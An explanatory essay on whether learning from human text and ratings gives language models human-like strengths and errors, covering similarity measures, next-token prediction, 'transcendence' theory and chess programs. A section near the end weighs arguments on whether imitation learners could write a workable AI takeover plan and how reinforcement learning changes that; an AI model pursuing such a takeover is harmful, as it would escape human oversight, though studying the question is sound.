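# Does learning from human judgment give AI models a human-shaped capability profile?

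## What the question means and how likeness is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text, chiefly by predicting text that people wrote. Their developers usually train them further on examples of good answers and on ratings from human judges. Since so much of this material comes from people, one might expect the models to resemble people in their strengths and weaknesses. Whether they do depends partly on the facts and partly on what "resemble" means, because a model can resemble people in one respect and differ from them in another.

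Language models make some mistakes that people also make and others that people probably wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on questions meant to be easy for people, and had human raters try the candidate questions too. One candidate question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four raters who answered it named a real treaty. Similarly, in about 8% of their wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle in which the testers had changed a detail. But some models, mostly the smallest, also worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which is hard to imagine from a person with pen and paper. This happened in 42 of the 132 failures on simple text procedures.

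A system's *capability profile* is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across tasks, as distinct from its average level. The question is whether learning from human text and ratings makes that profile human-shaped. To answer it, we need to know how much of the learning comes from people.

### Where people enter the training

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one the author wrote more likely. This repeats over an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans.

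*Instruction tuning* comes next. The procedure is much the same, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. People can write these pairs, but developers increasingly have other models write them, in which case people still influence the data, but indirectly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 4.9 million hours of processor time on a supercomputer to generate artificial training data.

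In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences so that it can score the many answers raters never read. The language model then produces answers and shifts towards the kind that score well. It learns to produce answers that raters approve of, which only partly overlap with correct answers. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

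In training on *verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a problem many times and a program, rather than human opinion, scores each attempt, for example by running code against tests or checking whether a proof is valid. Training makes successful attempts more likely, and a solution no person would have thought of gets the same reward as a familiar one. People still choose the problems and write the checks, however, and the model still starts from its pretraining on human text.

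The leading companies do not publish how much computing each kind of training takes in a current model, so the best measurements come from Olmo 3. Pretraining the larger model, with 32 billion adjustable numbers, took about 1.05 million of the 1.49 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) used in all the final training runs. For the reasoning version of that model, preference training and verifiable rewards together added about 97,000 GPU-hours to a base that had taken 1.12 million, or roughly 8% of the total. For the version that only follows instructions, the corresponding share was below 1%. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share when trial runs and failed experiments are included. Morrison and colleagues put it at 17% of all computing, excluding the generation of artificial data.

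The balance may be very different for other models. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into post-training and reinforcement learning by its maker, Cursor. This figure is a poor guide to general-purpose systems, because Composer 2.5 is a specialised coding model built on another company's open model, and because the figure does not separate verifiable rewards from the rest. It is clearer that reinforcement learning's share is growing than how large it is. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling it up. Experiments also give some reason to expect its share to grow with the computing budget, though only in toy systems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million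 adjustable numbers, the best share of computing to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For larger models in the same experiment, extra reinforcement learning hardly raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in sixteen tries.

Computing time is an awkward measure of how much each stage of training influences a model. Training with verifiable rewards spends most of its computing on generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 word fragments each for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. A whole attempt may yield only a single pass-or-fail result, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every fragment. So 17% of the computing could account for much less than 17% of what shapes the model, or conceivably more, if those results change exactly the behaviour that tests measure.

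### Three claims that are easy to run together

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, separate "human-level" intelligence, which means matching people's accuracy, from "human-like" intelligence, which means sharing their patterns of error, uncertainty and disagreement. For the present question it helps to split the human-like part once more. That gives three claims:

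- Same level: models reach about the scores that people reach, and no higher.
- Same difficulty order: the questions that are hard for people are the ones that are hard for models.
- Same mistakes: where people go wrong, models go wrong too, and with the same wrong answer.

An invented test shows how weakly the three are related. It has six questions with four options each, and A is always correct. The "typical person" answers correctly whenever more than half of people do, and otherwise gives the most popular wrong answer.

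| Question | People who get it right | Most popular wrong answer | Typical person | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | B | right | C | right | B |
| 2 | 85% | D | right | B | right | D |
| 3 | 70% | C | right | right | B | right |
| 4 | 55% | B | right | right | D | right |
| 5 | 45% | D | D | right | B | D |
| 6 | 30% | C | C | right | D | C |
| Score | | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

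Model X has exactly the typical person's score, but it fails the two questions that nearly everyone gets right and solves the two hardest. Model Y scores much lower. It gets only the two easiest questions right, so it follows the human order of difficulty, but none of its four wrong answers is the one people favour. Model Z fails both easy and hard questions, so it hardly follows human difficulty, but every wrong answer it gives is the popular one. A study that finds either a human score or human mistakes therefore hasn't established the other two kinds of likeness.

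### Putting numbers on likeness

Level is the simplest to measure, by comparing average scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a finer version. It would give people and models the same tasks in ten areas, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and calculate the percentage of people the model outperforms in each. The resulting "cognitive profile" shows where a model is above most people and where it is below them.

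For mistakes the usual starting point is *error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with image-recognition programs. It asks how often two solvers are right and wrong on the same questions, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction matters because two solvers who are nearly always right will agree nearly always, whatever they have in common. The formula is an old statistic, Cohen's kappa:

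kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their successes were independent. If a person gets 80% of the questions right and a model gets 60%, then by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so expected agreement is 0.56. If they agree on 70% of the questions, kappa is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. A kappa of zero would mean they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative kappa would mean that one tends to fail where the other succeeds.

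The 0.32 should be compared with a maximum of about 0.55, not 1, because the person and the model differ in accuracy. The person is right 20 percentage points more often, so on at least 20% of the questions the person must be right and the model wrong. Observed agreement can then be at most 0.80, and kappa at most 0.24 / 0.44. Any two solvers of unequal accuracy have a maximum kappa below 1. As a model improves past human level, this maximum falls, which may partly explain a falling kappa.

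People do not agree perfectly with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, reports an average kappa of 0.489 between pairs of human observers, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812. A model at 0.45 would therefore be about as consistent with people as people are with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, since such studies may score it against a panel's average, which could be easier to match than one erratic person.

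Geirhos and colleagues add two conditions. Both parties must answer the same questions, and neither may score close to chance or close to perfect. The upper limit is becoming a practical problem because the best models now score around 98% on many tests. Suppose two solvers each miss 2 questions out of 100. If they miss different questions, kappa is about −0.02, which suggests that their errors are unrelated. If they share just one miss, kappa is about 0.49, which suggests that they are as alike as two people.

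In the invented table, Model Y and Model Z both have a kappa of 0.4 with the typical person, the highest value their scores allow. The models are very different, but we need other measures to tell them apart.

One measure is the *difficulty correlation*, which shows how similarly questions rank from easy to hard for people and for a model. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compute it from school and language tests. They correlate the share of test takers who answered each question correctly with the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Because models are sensitive to the order of the options, they ask each question four times with the options rotated and average the results. Other researchers correlate ranks instead of raw values. In the table, with right as 1 and wrong as 0, the correlation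 is 0.84 for Model Y, about zero for Model Z and −0.84 for Model X. Unlike kappa, the difficulty correlation does not fall just because people or the model are more accurate overall. A model that scores 20 points above people on every question has a perfect difficulty correlation.

The two measures are more closely related than they look. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that when a model is compared with a panel of people instead of a single person, the numerator of kappa equals twice the covariance between the model's successes and the share of the panel that got each question right. Covariance is also the numerator of a correlation. When the models are compared with everyone in the table instead of only the typical person, Model Y still has a kappa of about 0.33, while Model Z's drops to roughly zero.

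Neither measure looks at which wrong answer was chosen. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and so overstates similarity. The remedy is to count how often both parties choose the same wrong option on the questions they both get wrong. If all wrong options were equally attractive, the rate expected by chance would be 1/(number of options − 1), or one third for four options. This baseline is probably too low for most real tests, because test writers include wrong options designed to tempt. If 60% of mistaken people choose one wrong option, 30% another and 10% the last, two people who err independently will match 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). A model that matches mistaken people 46% of the time therefore shares their errors as often as they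 share each other's, while one that matches them 60% of the time may just be choosing the most tempting wrong option every time.

These measures all concern behaviour. Two solvers with the same strategy should make similar errors, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that similar errors do not prove the same strategy.

### The same test for both

Comparing these numbers also assumes that the person and the model took the same test, and often they did not. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys because they lack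 control of their hands. A test that only measured whether they dropped toys would have missed what they know.

Firestone draws three rules from this: put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, or, where neither works, fit the task to each party. Image recognition provides an example of the second rule. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which no person would do, but the programs must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list too, people's choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict, so part of the difference had come from restricting the programs' answers. Applying the rules can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, which might only reflect their vocal tracts, but a chimpanzee whose trainers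 taught it sign language never acquired the grammar either.

The prompt is the equivalent of the answer sheet for language models. Andrew Lampinen, whose work on matched conditions Ying and colleagues cite, argued that models should get the same instructions as human participants. Burnell and colleagues would require the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools for people and models. Kelly and colleagues came fairly close to this. Their raters had pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or copy-and-paste, and the models ran without tools.

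Some conditions have no obvious human equivalent but can change the result a great deal. One is how long a model reasons before it answers, which developers let users set. Kelly and colleagues measured how often Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four variants of a question correctly on all four tries at each. On mathematical and rule-following questions it did so 97.5% of the time at the high setting and 55.1% at the low one. On questions about pictures the figures were 69.9% and 66.8%. So the setting determines which of the two kinds of question the model does better on. It isn't clear which setting corresponds to a person who spends about a minute on each question, as these raters typically did.

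Human scores can just as easily come out too low. People tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, while an algorithm can run thousands of trials. Human participants may also not try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, says evaluators should report how much time and which resources their human participants had, since a badly run human sample makes the model look stronger than it is.

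The choice of questions can also bias the comparison. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it. They therefore warn against comparing the absolute scores of people and models on their candidate questions, and compare only which categories were harder for each group.

### Which people?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population, the tasks and the resources, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. That is a good reason to name a reference group, but comparison is still possible. Burnell and colleagues specify a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of specialists would give a different human level, and quite possibly a different ordering of tasks by difficulty.

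A weak human comparison group can make a model look more capable than it is. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) gives the example of a comparison in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians' answers were replies on the internet forum Reddit. The opposite error is to hold a model to a standard that people do not meet, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". People make mistakes even on questions meant to need only common sense or perception. A single rater in Kelly and colleagues' work answered just 80.3% of such candidate questions correctly, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the raters rather than to faulty questions.

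A difficulty order belongs to a group in the same way. In the American school tests that Säuberli and colleagues used, only fourth-graders answered the fourth-grade questions, so a raw share of correct answers mixes the difficulty of a question with the age of the children who saw it. Psychologists who design tests deal with this through item response theory, which models the chance that a given person answers a given question correctly as

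c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers, and c the chance of success by guessing. Once the four quantities have been estimated from many test takers, one can compute how an average person should do on each question, and check whether the model's probabilities follow suit.

Measures of shared error only make sense where the right answer does not depend on whom one asks, as in arithmetic or counting. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine common AI tests of social and everyday reasoning, in which each question has one official answer. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that scored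 100% on that test would have disagreed with people more often than it agreed with them. For judgments of morality, humour or tact, a model should be compared with the whole spread of human answers.

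## What imitating human text should produce, in theory

The usual argument for expecting models to have human-shaped capabilities is that training pushes a model to reproduce what people write. Since that writing reflects what people know and can do, including their mistakes, the model would inherit their limits.

People mostly make this argument about level of ability. A reader commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay that argues against it, recalled skilled Google engineers saying that even huge networks must stop at human intelligence because the internet is human-level. In a related view, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect superhuman abilities to come from programs that learn mostly from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes them as writing that the knowledge extracted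 from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit".

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, base a safety argument on the same idea. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A program that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitation learner should imitate people well, so on this view it becomes safer as its training improves.

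### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the author's actual words, not on whether its writing could pass for a person's, and predicting the words can demand more ability than writing them did. Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The page's author could choose the primes and then multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it would have to factor that number to predict the primes, which is infeasible if they are large enough. Scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but a model has to guess how the experiment came out. People also spend hours or days revising a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

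A model can therefore keep improving its score after it has matched the people who wrote the text. This means human data doesn't have to limit a model to human ability, but we can't infer from it how far any real model will get. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a reply to Yudkowsky, using a variant of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games isn't impressive, because random play does as well.

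Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do, since their task is different from being a human and harder. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that human brains also work partly by predicting their next sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes much the same comparison. Kulveit thinks the important differences are in the data each system predicts and the limits on its memory and computing. Those differences could make a model's thinking more human or less, so the training objective alone doesn't determine the shape of the capability profile.

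They also disagree about mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that a system can predict an error without being prone to it, just as an actress who knows you well enough can reproduce your blunders on stage without being as error-prone as you are. Kulveit replied that a predictor with limited resources would rarely work this way. If people make an error systematically, the simplest way to predict it is often to run the same process that causes it. If the error is random, the predictor can learn only that such errors happen. This seems right to me as an argument about what would take the fewest resources, but nobody in the exchange tested it.

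Christiano asked whether a model does its useful thinking in order to predict people, or gets it from imitating their reasoning. One could test this by asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, and then asking it to continue a text in which a person reasons about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability consists of useful steps copied from people, and one would expect it to have copied human habits too. Christiano thought each method would be better in some respects.

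A commenter called titotal used chess as an example, arguing that a model trained on every human game would mainly learn to model human players, and that an ordinary chess engine would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user can ask the model for a game that White wins and get better moves than the players usually made.

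### How well people predict text

Models passed people years ago at the task used in pretraining, which is to predict the next *token* (a word or word fragment). *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a guessing game built from random web pages. The player guesses the next token, sees the right answer, and then guesses the one after it. The sixty players were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time.

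GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier write-up of the experiment, put GPT-3 at 49%, still far ahead of the human players. Even GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

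Some of the gap comes from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. It shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, though they could not tell whether word fragments had confused people or whole words simply suited them better. A commenter on the earlier write-up pointed out that when we call a Go program superhuman, we compare it with people who trained for years and are the best of a large population. Nobody has trained or selected people to guess tokens on anything like that scale.

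A single best guess also ignores the probabilities behind it. The usual measure of those is *perplexity*, which is 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely options. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people two candidates at a time, one real and one from a small model, and had them choose one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%. From the ratios one can work back to the probability of the true token:

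h(true token) = 1 / (sum over all tokens x of h(x) / h(true token))

The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of likely tokens. People scored worse than the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million adjustable numbers. This result is weaker evidence than the guessing game, because some players found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

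However, GPT-2 did not write better than people. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must spread probability over all the plausible ones, including wording choices that no reader would care about. So a model can be superhuman at its training task but below human level at nearly everything people want from it.

Reading times can show whether the same words are hard for people and models, in addition to how their overall performance compares. People slow down at words they did not expect, so researchers compare the time spent on each word with a model's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better in earlier studies, but matched them worse in studies from about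 2022 on, which used larger models and more data. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models match reading times best when they behave like *n-gram* models, which only count how often a word follows the few words before it.

Oh and Linzen attribute the divergence to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion. "Tupelo" is therefore easy for a model to predict in a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born, but hard for many readers. Models also have near-perfect access to all the earlier text. People stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models show only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can track several interpretations at once. The evidence on long-term memory is still mostly correlational, but in experiments,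 restricting a model's access to earlier words has generally made it more like human readers.

So even when the task was predicting human text, the order of difficulty became less like the order for humans as performance improved. This may not hold for exam questions or reasoning problems, where a good memory for phrases helps less.

### How a model can outperform everyone it learned from

Even a model that imitates perfectly need not be limited to the level of one person, because it learns from many. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this idea a precise form. Suppose there are k people, whom they call experts whatever their skill. Given a question x, person i gives the answer y with probability f_i(y|x). Each training example comes from a person picked at random, so the data as a whole follow the average:

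f̄(y|x) = (f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k

Each answer earns a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R(f) is the average reward from answering according to f. A model f̂ achieves *transcendence* if

R(f̂) > max(R(f_1), …, R(f_k))

That is, the model has to beat the best person in the group, not the typical one.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that plain imitation cannot do this. With unlimited data and no restriction on what the model can represent, the training score is best when the model's probabilities equal those in the data, so f̂ = f̄. Drawing an answer from f̄ is equivalent to picking one of the k people at random and letting that person answer. The expected reward is then the average of R(f_1), …, R(f_k), which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the argument for human limits is correct in this setting.

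But users rarely want a random draw from everything people might say. Most systems have a setting called *temperature*, written τ, which controls how strongly the model favours likely answers. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature of 0.1 raises the first answer's probability to 99.9%.

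The most probable answer under f̄ is the one with the most support among the k people, so sampling at a temperature near zero works like a plurality vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when this vote beats the best individual. The vote wins, for example, if the data come from one person who knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random. It also wins if several people are each right within their own field and guess at random outside it, provided the test covers more than one field.

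Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games played on Lichess. They did not give the models the board or the rules. Each model learned only from players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then rated the models in 300 games each against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. They had calibrated those settings against Maia, a family of programs built to predict human moves.

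The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They did not surpass their sources at a temperature of 1, where the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning after a move rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

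The model capped at 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. Players rated 1500 mostly share the same weaknesses, so a vote among them can't correct these. In positions common enough to measure, moves did vary less in the data from stronger players. But that measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, and the same pattern might arise because such a small network can learn only so much without seeing the board.

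### When the crowd is wrong

A vote removes *idiosyncratic errors*, which vary from person to person, and keeps *shared errors*, which most people make on the same question. For example, a test might have 100 questions. On 90 of them, each person has a 70% chance of being right, independently of everyone else. On the other 10, a common misconception leads most people to the same wrong answer, and only 20% are right.

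| Who answers | 90 ordinary questions | 10 with a shared misconception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 63 | 2 | 65 |
| Model that samples at random from human answers | 63 | 2 | 65 |
| Model that gives the most common human answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The voting model's figure of 90 is based on a large crowd. With five voters, the majority would be right on about 84% of the ordinary questions, and with fifteen on about 95%.

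The model scores far above human level, but every mistake it still makes is one that people make too, and it does worse than people on the ten misleading questions. It also scores higher than people do on the measures of human likeness. Its difficulty correlation with the crowd is 1, because it fails exactly the questions that people find hardest. Its error consistency with a randomly chosen person is about 0.24, compared with about 0.10 between two randomly chosen people, because most of a person's errors are specific to that person. A score well above the human range is therefore not evidence that a model avoids human mistakes.

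Even when most people are wrong, the right answer can be the most common one if the wrong answers are spread out. If 20% of people are right and the other 80% are split evenly over five wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 16% of the votes and the right answer wins with 20%. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a simulation in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They created a network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each simulated expert some true facts and some randomly altered ones. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

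Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*, and they doubt that it is enough in practice, because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. What may help is that people write more about what they know. *Skill selection* means that the model follows whoever is best informed on the question at hand. For two experts a and b, it requires that

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

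where r_a and r_b are their rewards on a question, g_a and g_b are the shares of the text on that question that each of them wrote, and E is the average over the test. Put simply, whoever is better on a question should also tend to be the one who writes about it. In a second simulation, where each expert had only 1% or 10% of the facts right, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts with different specialities and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

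Selection could produce right answers to the ten misleading questions in the example, but only if informed people write considerably more than others. If one person in five knows the answer and the other four agree on a wrong one, the informed person has to write more than four times as much on the subject as each of the others. This is plausible for tax law or cryptography, but seems less plausible for a popular belief that people repeat constantly and experts seldom correct.

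*Skill generalisation* is the most ambitious of the three because the model answers questions that none of its sources could. Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that join two facts, each known to a different expert. After training on single facts and on 80,000 joined facts, each within one expert's knowledge, a model with a billion parameters got 34% of the cross-expert questions right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. More varied phrasing raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%. But they note that writing out the intermediate fact turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows each step.

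### What this does to the safety argument

Denoising alone does little to weaken Cohen and Hutter's argument. If none of the people in the data would ever take a certain step, the model gives it no probability, and lowering the temperature will not produce it. However, ordinary steps can add up to something no contributor could have done, as when a chess model trained on 1000-rated players plays a whole game at a 1500 level.

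Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, two of which concern whether a model stays within human limits. David Krueger had suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might learn the wrong description. They answer that the learner has to account for all of its data, and that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to guarantee a goal, so an advanced learner would notice the difference.

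The other objection comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own output as the story of a superintelligent AI and continues that story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author could describe an AI takeover but could not write a plan that works, so a model imitating the author would not write one either. But if a model can combine what different people know, through skill generalisation, the limits of any single author are no longer a reliable guide to what it can write. The simulations show this only for pairs of made-up facts, and combining those is far simpler than devising a workable plan to take over the world.

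Cohen and Hutter restrict their claim to imitators. They contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Their argument therefore does not cover a model once reinforcement learning has given it long-term goals.

### What the theory leaves out

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data, a model that can fit any pattern, and people who all answer the same range of questions and contribute equally. Training on real text meets none of these conditions. A few prolific writers can outweigh everyone else, and many questions come up so rarely that few people have answered them. The voting also happens one token at a time. This hardly matters in chess, where a move is only a few characters long, but in ordinary prose people can phrase the same right answer in many ways,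 which splits its vote, while the votes for a popular slogan all go to the same wording.

The theory also does not cover new ideas. Zhang and colleagues write that their results show "just denoising of errors" and offer no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture the discovery of new skills.

Finally, the theory covers only the imitation stage. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 it had become an academic question what a model trained purely on human text could do, because developers were also using artificial data, RLHF and other kinds of training. RLHF can add the raters' own errors, and verifiable rewards can remove errors that people share. On the ten misleading questions in the example, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 answers correctly in one attempt out of five.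 Rewarding the correct attempts could train away the mistakes that voting preserves.

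## Chess and Go: learning from human games versus self-play

Language models go through so many kinds of training that it is hard to trace a strength or weakness to any one of them. The comparison is cleaner in board games, where researchers have trained very similar networks, some on records of human games and others on games a program played against itself. Differences in how these networks play give some evidence of what human data contributes.

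### Two ways to train the same network

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced for the company DeepMind, shows how close the two methods are. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that looks at a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability p(a) for each possible move a. The other is a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

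(z − v)² − (sum over moves a of π(a) log p(a)) + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result and π(a) is the target probability for each move. To train on human games, the researchers set π to 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move. The network then learns to predict people's moves, much as a language model learns to predict their words. (They also gave the forecast of the result only a hundredth of its usual weight.)

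In self-play the targets come from *tree search*, looking ahead through possible continuations. The network starts by playing at random. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. It then sets the target π according to how often the search chose each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, which in turn improves the next search. The program needs the rules and the final result of each game, but no human games.

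### How closely Maia follows human players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, applied the first method to chess. They trained nine networks, together called Maia, each on 12 million games between Lichess players in a single 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. They compared each network's most likely move with the move a person played in about 500,000 new positions per band. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made in a rush at the end. Maia does not search, and adding a little search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

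The comparison engines were Stockfish, tested at several search depths, and Leela, tested at several stages of its training. Stockfish combined search with rules written by experts, and Leela is an open-source program that learns by self-play.

| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
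| Leela, medium strength | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

A chess position has more than 30 legal moves on average, so all of these figures are far above chance. None could come near 100%, because even the same person may choose a different move in the same position on another day.

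Limiting Stockfish's search made it weaker but did not make it play like weaker people. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the deeper-searching versions generally predicted even weak players' moves better. A program can play at someone's level without choosing that person's moves. The medium-strength Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Only the Maia networks were most accurate near a particular rating, usually one band above the players they had learned from. The one-band gap may be the voting effect from the previous section, since the most common move in a band leaves out many individual mistakes.

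### Predicting mistakes

All the programs predicted good moves better than bad ones, because a good move is often obvious and there are many ways to go wrong. But Maia was almost always better than Leela at predicting blunders too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test in which half the moves were blunders, the network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board position. Adding information such as the players' ratings and remaining time raised this to 71.7%.

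Predicting a group's mistakes was easier, possibly because grouping players averages out their idiosyncratic errors. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. However, positions that recur this often come almost entirely from the beginning or end of a game, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

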